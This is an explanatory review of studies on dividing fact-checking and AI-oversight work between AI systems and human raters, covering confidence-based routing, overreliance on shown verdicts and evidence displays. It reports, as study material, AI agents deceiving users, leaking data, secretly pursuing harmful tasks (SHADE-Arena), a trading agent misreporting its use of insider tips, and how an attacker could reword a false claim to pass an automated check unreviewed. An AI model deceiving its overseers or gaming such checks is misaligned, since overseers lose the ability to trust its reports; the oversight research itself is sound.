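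The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50% and moves further from zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If the two sources are independent and "true" and "false" are equally common, *b* and *c* should both be 1. The table applies the estimated weights to an invented case in which the person's own evidence justifies a probability of 20%.

| | *b* (AI) | *c* (own evidence) | Answer if the AI is at 50% | Answer if the AI is at 80% |
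|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 10% | 25% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 23% | 30% |

When the AI's estimate is 80% and their own evidence points to 20%, the fact-checkers and the radiologists should both be undecided, but both groups side with their own evidence. The fact-checkers do so because they treat their own 20% as if it were 10%. The radiologists interpret their own evidence correctly but change their judgment only a little in response to the AI.

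Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, but two studies with different people, tasks and AI systems can't establish it, and neither team preregistered this part of its analysis. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, report that people keep putting weight on their first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate, which fits either explanation.

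The right training depends on the cause of the problem. Showing the radiologists the AI's track record might help them, but the fact-checkers need to learn how often they themselves are wrong. That may be hard to teach. They remained overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every claim, which is feedback that most experiments on human-AI teams leave out. However, thirty claims in under an hour may be too few to learn from.

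The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. This mattered little among the fact-checkers. Seeing the prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made them less accurate when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued in an editorial for a clear separation of roles, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, also suggested training the AI to look at information that people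 are not already using, even if this makes the AI less accurate by itself.

If people discount an AI's 75% confidence, showing them 100% instead would probably make them more accurate only for a while. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerating this way would raise the accuracy of assisted people to 74.7% if they kept responding to the numbers as before. But people would presumably notice in time that answers marked "100%" are often wrong. Once they had learned what the inflated numbers meant, their accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly worse than when the AI reports its actual confidence.

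People also try less hard when the AI sounds sure. They spent about 40% less time on claims at *x* = 1 than on claims at *x* = 0.5. Spending less time would make sense if they then followed the AI, since there is little point in looking up something that is almost certainly true, but they still sometimes overruled it. The loss of accuracy was small in this experiment. Seeing the AI's number made people's own evidence about 2.7 points less accurate on claims that the AI rated below 0.25, and had no clear effect on other claims. The loss could be much larger with an AI that is often confident and wrong, because people who check less accept more of its errors.

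### What changes with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was two years old by the time the August 2026 version appeared, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They asked the new model about 5,000 of the claims and worked out how each policy would perform, using V as they had measured it in stage 1 rather than running a new experiment with people.

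| AI | AI alone | Assisted people decide everything | Automation plus disclosure | Share of claims that go to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web access, the best design beats full automation by 0.4 points before rounding. People would still judge about one claim in seven, but most of those claims lie near the cut-offs, where people and the AI are almost equally accurate.

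The third column matters more to anyone who insists on a human decision. With GPT-4o, letting assisted people decide every claim was no less accurate than using the AI alone, and by this estimate was slightly more accurate. With Sol, it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, or 34 extra errors per 1,000 claims. A better AI is confident about more claims, and those are the claims on which these people do worse than the AI. The loss would shrink if people learned to trust the stronger model more, but the calculation assumes they don't.

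Even the 0.4 points may overstate what people add. When Agarwal and colleagues measured V, participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which may well be why people did better than chance on the claims it was unsure about. Sol has already searched, so if it is still at 50%, a person with a search link and 47 seconds will probably be right less than 62% of the time.

The reference answers are also too unreliable to support fine comparisons at this level. The researchers checked 20 of the claims on which Sol disagreed with the label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share holds generally, only about 5% of Sol's verdicts are clear mistakes, not 13.6%. In their own review of 50 random claims, the researchers disagreed with three labels and found three claims that the evidence could not settle, though they describe errors in the database as rare. Those six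 claims are 12% of the sample, which is close to Sol's error rate. Calibrating an AI against faulty labels also makes its stated confidence too low, because the calibration counts some right answers as wrong. Some claims may go to people only for this reason.

The estimate may understate Sol's performance. The researchers had to ask Sol to state a probability, which it tended to round, and the same method cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%. The estimate could also overstate Sol's performance, because a model with web access could in principle find the FEVEROUS answers online, although a model that had done so would presumably make fewer errors.

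### When the cut-offs would be wrong

The numbers 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to these participants and claims, so they aren't suitable for use elsewhere. The method is easier to apply elsewhere, but it requires several things that fact-checkers can't assume they will have.

People working alone in the experiment were right 68.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 65.4% they would have scored by calling every claim true. Professional fact-checkers should do better, which would widen the range of claims worth giving them. If they were right 85% of the time regardless of the AI's estimate, a newsroom should automate only claims where the AI's estimated probability of truth is below 0.15 or above 0.85. Choosing good judges seems to matter more than fine-tuning the cut-offs. When Agarwal and colleagues split participants by performance on earlier claims, predicted accuracy under the best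 policy was 76.5% for the better half and 74.0% for the rest. Giving each half its own cut-offs added only 0.3 points.

Every claim came from Wikipedia, and the researchers removed those that Wikipedia could not settle, along with most of those whose truth changes over time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the claims were also politically neutral and that participants had no reason to prefer one answer. Wikipedia may have no page that settles a politician's claim about last month's crime figures, and people may not want to believe the answer. It is hard to guess whether people would add more on claims like this, because they can phone a statistics office, or less, because their loyalties get in the way.

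Calibration is easy with 42,000 labelled claims but much harder for a newsroom with a few hundred. An AI can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on a particular subject. Suppose it is right on 90% of all the claims it gives 0.9 confidence, but on only 60% of those about local councils. The rule would still let the AI decide the council claims, and nobody would notice the errors because no person reviews those claims. People who judged every claim would at least have a chance to catch them.

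No one was trying to fool the AI, either. Someone who wants to spread a false claim, and has access to the same model, could reword the claim until it scores above the upper cut-off and passes without human review. Sending uncertain claims to people guards against errors only when the AI's confidence is low, and a successful attack makes it high.

The comparison between V(*x*) and max(*x*, 1 − *x*) also treats all errors as equally bad and human time as free. Agarwal and colleagues allow the designer to score outcomes differently. A newsroom that fears publishing a falsehood more than delaying a true story should do so, because the two cut-offs that maximise accuracy would not be the best ones for it. Counting the cost of staff time would favour more automation. With Sol, people would have to check 139 of every 1,000 claims to get four more right, and at 47 seconds per check that is nearly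 two hours of work. Whether that is worth it depends on the claims. People could also help more if they had better material. These participants got a number and a search link, whereas the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues also saw evidence that the AI had gathered.

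## Giving people the uncertain claims, with evidence

People can see from a probability that the AI is unsure about a claim, but not why. That may be one reason probabilities helped so little on the uncertain claims in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Jain and colleagues also sent people only the claims their AI was unsure of, but showed them search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict, or some mixture of these. In every version they tried, sending the uncertain claims to people worked better than using the AI alone. Showing evidence helped raters who were fairly new to the task, but practised raters did about as well without it.

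### How the checker reaches a verdict

The 1,918 test sentences come from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters see the whole answer because they couldn't tell from the sentence alone that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

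The checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that Jain and colleagues trained on fact-checks by skilled human raters. For every sentence, as for the one about strawberries, it searches for evidence for and against each claim. It gets about five results per query and keeps searching until it has enough evidence to judge all the claims. A program then confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the search results.

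Each confidence score is based on 50 runs, about 33 of which pass the format check on average. The score can't fall below 0.5 because only two verdicts are in use.

Raters who get the AI's help see only one of these runs, the majority-side run that scored highest with a reward model. The reward model is a second AI system that predicts which of two fact-checks skilled raters would prefer. Showing only one run matters most on uncertain sentences. At a confidence of 0.6, four in ten usable runs reached the opposite verdict, but the rater sees only a well-made case for the majority verdict.

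Agreement between runs does not always indicate accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly in all twelve settings it tested. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its runs agreed. Jain and colleagues' checker did much better, perhaps because it could look things up and the sentences it checked were easier. Anyone copying the method would first need to test how well agreement predicts accuracy on their own claims.

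### What routing adds

The raters came from Prolific, which had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, they rated every sentence without the AI's help but could search the web. Each sentence got about five ratings. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, calls this a deliberate "sandwich" in which the raters are weaker than the AI and the AI is weaker than expert fact-checkers.

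People still did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The first row of this table follows from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of raters right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The sentences that trouble the AI are harder for people too, but people's accuracy drops by only 11 points while the AI's drops by 32. Routing makes use of that difference:

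gain over the AI alone = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences)

People take 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%, and are 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI. Multiplying the two gives an overall accuracy gain of 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The best policy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also gained 1.6 points over its AI, though that AI was weaker and the claims were different.

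Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. They call the lack of a separate set of sentences for choosing the threshold a key limitation. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and when they collected new ratings in the third wave, the best thresholds fell between 0.62 and 0.72. The gain doesn't seem to depend much on the exact threshold, at least for this AI and these sentences.

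Errors that nobody reviews set a harder limit. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 had confidence above 0.62. Even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Some of those 125 may be mistakes in the reference answers, but better raters and displays can't fix the rest.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

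In the second wave, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at once, each with its own raters. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could mislead them. All the groups rated sentences from the 611 on which the AI's confidence was at most 0.75, in case assistance changed the best threshold. The results below cover the 280 sentences with confidence at or below 0.62. They are averages for individual raters because each sentence had too few ratings for a useful majority vote.

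Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. Raters shown search results and evidence (quotations the AI had selected) were right 73.3% of the time. No other display clearly improved accuracy. Raters were right 68.7% of the time with search results alone and 64.9% with debate, the only display that scored below the unassisted baseline.

As Bridgers points out, such averages can hide harm on the sentences the AI gets wrong, so the next table shows those sentences separately. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from unassisted raters.

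| What raters saw | AI-correct sentences | AI-wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
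| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict accepted more of its right answers than anyone else, but they also accepted more of its wrong ones, so the help and the harm nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict but no confidence score were right 69.8% of the time overall. They were right on 86% of the sentences the AI judged correctly, which implies they were right on only about 45% of the sentences it got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters.

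Showing people only the evidence helped less but did no detectable harm. One likely reason is that the AI can reach a wrong verdict from accurate quotations. If it finds the right page but misreads it, someone who sees only the page can still get the answer right. Jain and colleagues note that their measure counts an item as AI-wrong whenever the final verdict is wrong, even if everything the rater saw was correct.

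Which of the two displays works better depends on how often the AI is right. If people responded to each display as they did here, whatever the mix of sentences, adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence would raise their scores by about 7 points on sentences the AI got right and lower them by about 19 on sentences it got wrong. The addition would therefore help only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and at that level people have little to add. If the AI were right on 90% of the sentences, these raters would score about 82%, so it would be better to use the AI alone. Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern in the third wave. Some of the fuller displays did better than evidence at higher levels of confidence, but there the AI alone did better still. Mixing displays according to the AI's confidence brought no improvement.

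Most of the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations. Raters who saw only the search results spent longer on each sentence than any other group and were hardly more accurate than unassisted raters. But the AI makes a judgment when it chooses quotations, as the two vitamin C figures showed.

The case for showing evidence alone is weaker than it may look from the table. The study compared nine displays with one baseline, so chance could produce at least one difference as convincing as the 6-point gain up to a fifth of the time. Evidence was clearly better than debate and the verdict with a confidence score, but not clearly better than the other six displays. The study also had only about 111 sentences that the AI got wrong, too few to rule out that evidence did a little harm on them. Shi and colleagues are about right to call evidence-focused assistance "a promising starting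 point".

This was a rather weak test of debate. Raters saw two of the AI's reports, the highest-scoring one for "accurate" and the highest-scoring one for "inaccurate". Nobody had trained the AI to argue a side, and neither report answered the other, so raters never saw the attack on weak points that is supposed to make debate work. They also had twice as much text to read as with the next longest display. Their accuracy barely differed from that of unassisted raters on either kind of sentence, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the material. Still, seeing both sides seems to have removed the over-reliance that a single report with a verdict produced.

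### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues had to rerun the evidence experiment with more ratings per sentence to find out how accurate a majority vote would be. This time they opened it to everyone who had taken part before. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority verdict, from about six ratings per sentence, was right on 84.5%. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the study's best result and 2 percentage points above routing to unassisted raters in the first wave.

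In the third wave, Jain and colleagues compared unassisted raters with three of the displays on all 1,918 sentences, again recruiting from the whole pool. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, higher than the less practised raters had scored with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a clear difference to these raters. Seeing the AI's full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the second wave, raters who saw the same display had been slightly more accurate than the unassisted baseline. As people get better at a task, an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time can correct fewer of their mistakes and can turn more of their right answers into wrong ones.

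Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to raters' experience with this task and with similar fact-checking work for other Google teams. Better raters may also have been more likely to return, which would also improve the averages. A designer who wants better judges would need to know which explanation is right to decide whether to train people or select them more carefully.

Practice with AI help does not always make people better on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), discussing items with a chatbot raised participants' accuracy on those items by about 21 points. But their accuracy on new items, judged without the chatbot at the end of each session, declined over the four-week study. Jain and colleagues' results may differ because some of their raters had worked without any AI, and the unassisted task required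 all of them to look for evidence themselves.

Bonus pay had a smaller effect than practice. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance, though these raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong. The advantage of evidence over no assistance shrank from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer clear. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdicts still followed wrong verdicts.

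### How much of the 91.3% comes from evidence

The 89.3% and 91.3% figures come from raters working at different times, with different amounts of practice and different numbers of ratings per sentence. The third wave helps separate the effects of these differences. Every figure below uses majority votes and the same threshold of 0.62.

| Ratings used for the 280 uncertain sentences | Average ratings per sentence | Total accuracy |
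|---|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | – | 87.7% |
| First wave, unassisted | 5.3 | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence experiment | 6.4 | 91.3% |
| Third wave, unassisted | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| Third wave, full output with confidence | 3.6 | 88.9% |

Unassisted raters in the third wave achieved half of the 2-point rise, even though they had fewer votes per sentence. The remaining point could come from evidence or from the larger panels. The fairest comparison is within the third wave, where raters had similar experience and panels were the same size. Evidence added 0.2 points there, or about four sentences out of 1,918.

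Evidence can still help. The second-wave experiments ran side by side, so practice can't explain the 6-point gain there. The simplest explanation is that evidence and practice help in some of the same ways. Someone new to fact-checking may not know what to search for or which sources to trust. Good quotations make up for that, but an experienced rater finds them anyway. If so, most of the rise to 91.3% would have happened without the evidence display, and professional fact-checkers would probably gain little from it on claims like these. It could help them more on harder claims, for which even a professional struggles to find sources. As *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* notes, Jain and colleagues studied only one domain and one type of task.

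Large panels also take many hours of paid work. At the pace of the repeated evidence experiment, roughly ten ratings per paid hour, six ratings on each of the 280 sentences would take about 170 hours. That would add around 69 right answers to what the AI gets alone, or one for every two and a half hours of work. A single practised rater per sentence, with no assistance, would bring the total to 89.7% on average. At the first wave's pace of about 13 ratings an hour, this would take around 22 hours and add 38 right answers, or one for about every 35 minutes of work. A newsroom with limited staff would probably do better to send each uncertain claim to one experienced person and save the panels for claims where a mistake would do serious harm.

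## Whether the same division works on other oversight tasks

Checking facts in a chatbot's answers is one kind of AI oversight, the work of catching AI systems' mistakes and misbehaviour. Other kinds include judging whether an assistant is deceiving its user or whether a robot should refuse an order. Rishub Jain, who led the fact-checking study, also led two larger projects that tried routing on tasks like these. In both, people could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but the AI's confidence rarely showed which ones. Almost all of the gain from routing came from factual questions.

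### A gain of four answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required specialist knowledge, a web search or close reading of a long story. Others were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also recruited more than 420 laypeople through Prolific, had at least three of them answer each question, and used the majority answer.

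The AI got 98.3% of one set of questions right, so the researchers left that set out of the routing tests. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence scores and choose cut-offs, which left 952 for testing. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the panels on 49.9%. The best routers were right on 69.3%, or four more questions than the AI alone.

On 85 questions (8.9%), the panels were right and the AI was wrong, so routing could add at most 85 correct answers. The router sent only nine of those questions to people. Since it finished with four more correct answers than the AI alone, it must also have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong human ones.

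The difference between nine and five could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect this small. That is barely above the 5% probability of a positive result at the usual significance threshold when there is no effect, so the result could hardly show whether a small effect existed. The researchers had planned for a gain like the one in the fact-checking study, which they calculated would take 1,500 questions to detect. By a rough calculation from those two numbers, nine and five, the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of just over one point.

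The AI's average confidence in each group of questions suggests why the router found so few of the 85.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on the questions that nobody got right. Low confidence indicates that a question is hard, but good routing depends on whether a person would do better. Even the best confidence cut-off, chosen with hindsight on the same 952 questions, would have reached only 69.5%.

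In the fact-checking study, panels were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. Here, on the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident for each type of task, the panels scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of those questions to people would have made the results slightly worse.

### Two kinds of help, and where they failed

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance on the same 122 questions. In top-2 assistance, people see the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before they give their own. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own accuracy. Most of the gain came on questions where the AI was right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance.

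People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call overreliance. But they did no worse on those questions than people without assistance, so on average the suggestions failed to help but didn't lower accuracy. The results look worse for some types of question. On the 20 questions that needed a web search, panel accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, which was also the AI's score. Suggestions also seemed to hurt accuracy on tedious puzzles, where a careful person could work out the answer but a suggestion offered a shortcut. When the right answer was the second suggestion, people tended to overlook it.

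In subtask delegation, the AI splits a question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about, asks a person about the rest, and combines the answers. This suits questions that chain several facts together, because someone can look up each fact separately. On average, the AI split a question into about nine subtasks and sent about two of them to people. On the web-search questions, panels got 11 of 20 right, compared with 9 unassisted.

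On the 17 deception questions, every majority answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI that divided up the task created ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people filling in the gaps never got to judge it.

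Delegation also reduced the number of right answers on 12 graduate-level science questions, from six to one. On some of these questions, the AI answered every subtask itself with at least 90% confidence and still reached a wrong conclusion. Over all 122 questions, panels using delegation scored 29.5%, almost six percentage points below unassisted panels.

### More for people to correct

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which people had more to contribute. In July and August 2026 they collected 35,613 judgments from 416 lay raters on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. They had reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and most often rejected one because AI already did too well on it. On one rejected test, which involved finding hidden backdoors in computer code, the AI scored 95.8%. The results therefore describe oversight tasks that were hard for these models, which may be a shrinking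 share of all oversight.

On these tasks, panels of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. The people alone were right on 12.7% of the questions and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so an oracle router, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would have scored 78.0%. People also complemented Sonnet better than a second AI, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did. On the 3,163 test questions, an oracle router would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and people, and 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini.

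Shi and colleagues changed both kinds of assistance to discourage blind copying. Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, without stating its confidence. Gemini delegated subtasks, now in several rounds and with an explanation of why each one mattered. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help, or about 220 fewer corrected errors, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's.

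The new designs left people with little independent work to do. On a lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

One lie-detection question involves an AI trading agent that buys shares after insider tips. It tells its manager that it considered the tips but did not act directly on them. The reference answer is "not deceptive", because the message mentions the tips, although that is debatable. All three unassisted raters agreed with the reference answer. Three others who saw Sonnet's suggestion that the agent was trying to hide its real reasons all answered "deceptive", with less confidence than the unassisted raters. Sonnet was unsure enough that a router would have sent this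 question to people, who would have corrected its error only if they had not seen its suggestion.

Shi and colleagues' comparisons are observational, so they can't show that assistance caused the fall in corrections. The assistants also had no web search, even on factual questions where the AI working alone had it. That probably explains much of the worst result, a 26-point drop in people's accuracy on web-search questions when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. But the lack of search can't explain why people also rejected fewer dangerous plans when checking detailed plans for a household robot, a task that needs no search. They correctly rejected 89.7% of the dangerous plans unassisted, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

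### Why confidence was a poor guide

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. That is a harsh standard, since nobody knows beforehand which source will be better on a given dataset. The average also gives a dataset with 58 test questions about as much weight as one with 1,227. Across all test questions, the best router for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, a gain of 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, compared with the oracle's gain of 12 points.

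For routing to work, the AI's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68.

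An AI can reach those figures without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones within any one subject. Suppose it answers 100 geography questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 90 right, then answers 100 questions about deception with 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.70. But within each subject, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. The router can send all the deception questions to people or none of them, and sending them helps only if people get more than 60% right.

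Shi and colleagues found that, even after recalibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points for all datasets combined, but 14 to 18 points within individual datasets.

On the deception questions in the earlier study, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the AI's confidence, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Recalibrating can't fix this, because lowering every confidence score of 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

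The reference answers may partly explain this result. The dataset that contributed most to it, SHADE-Arena, consists of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and may secretly pursue a harmful one. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive only if the agent succeeded at the harmful task. An agent that tried and failed counted as innocent, and an AI that confidently called it suspicious counted as wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found a transcript in which the agent had leaked data, as the AI said, but the label implied that the AI was wrong. The figure of 0.5 may therefore make the AI's confidence look worse than it is, but nobody has counted how many labels have this problem.

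Still, any router that relies on confidence will never send confident errors to a person. On dangerous household tasks, one of Shi and colleagues' routers missed 39 corrections that people would have made, because all five of Sonnet's sampled answers agreed in each case. Another router, paired with Gemini, sent only 54 of the 3,163 test questions to people and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections.

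Newer models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of saying that they don't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for factual questions, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The October figures accompanying the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

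A newsroom can use an AI's refusals to decide which questions to send to people, without calibrating the AI's confidence. If it sent only the refused questions, people would see about 96 of every 100 that Argon couldn't answer correctly, but only 41 of every 100 that Astra couldn't. Astra's responses to the other 59 would look like ordinary answers unless the newsroom had another way to spot them. A model that guesses may still report low confidence, which these rates don't measure. A model that rarely gives a wrong answer instead of refusing doesn't necessarily know much, either. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate of such wrong answers, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

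### Routing by the kind of question

The content of a question might show where people are better, even if confidence doesn't. Xu and colleagues noticed that people caught AI assistants using social tricks, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written instructions and had another small model, GPT-5.4-mini, decide whether a person or the AI should answer each question. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored about 1 point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better than the AI on lie detection and worse on cultural knowledge.

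In the new data, on one group of lie-detection questions, about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly accused the agent 31 times when people correctly cleared it. The reverse happened only twice. On simple household tasks, people correctly refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet correctly accepted, but a designer who values preventing accidents over convenience might accept those extra refusals.

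A rule such as "if the person refuses, refuse" would have worked well here, but it requires a person to look at every request, which loses the time that routing saves. The rule also comes from looking back at the answers. The patterns from the earlier study looked convincing too but didn't carry over, so a designer would need to test any such rule on new cases.

Training a model to predict errors may be more promising. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that uses the model's reasoning to estimate whether its answer is right. On two of the earlier study's deception datasets, including SHADE-Arena, the add-on had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for checking how often repeated answers agreed. Routing with the add-on still didn't consistently beat the better single source.

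### What is left of the fact-checking result

Routing did help in both studies on web-search questions, the task closest to fact-checking. The table shows the best router that used unassisted people.

| AI | Test questions | AI alone | Panels alone | Best router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (Xu and colleagues) | 180 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Shi and colleagues) | 240 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% |
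| Gemini 3 Flash (Shi and colleagues) | 240 | 89.2% | 80.4% | 89.6% |

Only the 5-point gain with Sonnet is clearly more than chance, because the gains in the first and last rows amount to three questions and one question. Yet Gemini alone was more accurate than Sonnet and people combined, so a newsroom using Sonnet would have gained more accuracy by switching to Gemini than by hiring panels of three.

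Factual questions also account for nearly all the gains in the overall results. In Xu and colleagues' study, three of the four extra right answers came from web-search questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, pairing Sonnet with unassisted people added about 30 right answers on the web-search and cultural-knowledge questions but produced no net gain on the other six datasets.

Part of the gain on cultural knowledge may come from people assuming that each question has only one true answer, rather than from their knowledge of culture. Each question lists several possible answers, which people and AI mark true or false, and nearly all the questions have exactly one true answer. People mostly did better than Sonnet when it marked several answers true, and mostly did worse when it marked only one. Telling Sonnet in its instructions to expect one true answer might have had the same effect.

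The fact-checking result therefore seems to hold for claims that an ordinary person can look up, but there is little evidence that it holds for other tasks. A plausible reason is that a layperson with a search engine can often find a fact that the AI missed, but can't solve a chemistry problem that the AI got wrong. On the 20 web-search questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, panels scored 45% and the model scored 30%, similar to the panels' advantage on uncertain sentences in the fact-checking study. But the studies also used different models and confidence measures, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

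Professionals might do better on the other tasks, since a fraud investigator could notice things in a transcript that a layperson would miss. The studies may also understate what people know that AI doesn't. Xu and colleagues let even their unassisted raters use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, and raters who used them would tend to repeat an AI's mistakes.

Neither study tested the evidence-only display that had helped less practised fact-checkers. Both showed people the AI's suggested answers or its answers to subtasks, which are closer to the verdicts that had misled fact-checkers. The results are another reason for designers to be careful about showing people the AI's conclusions, but they don't show whether evidence alone would help on tasks other than fact-checking.

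## What the AI should show the person who judges

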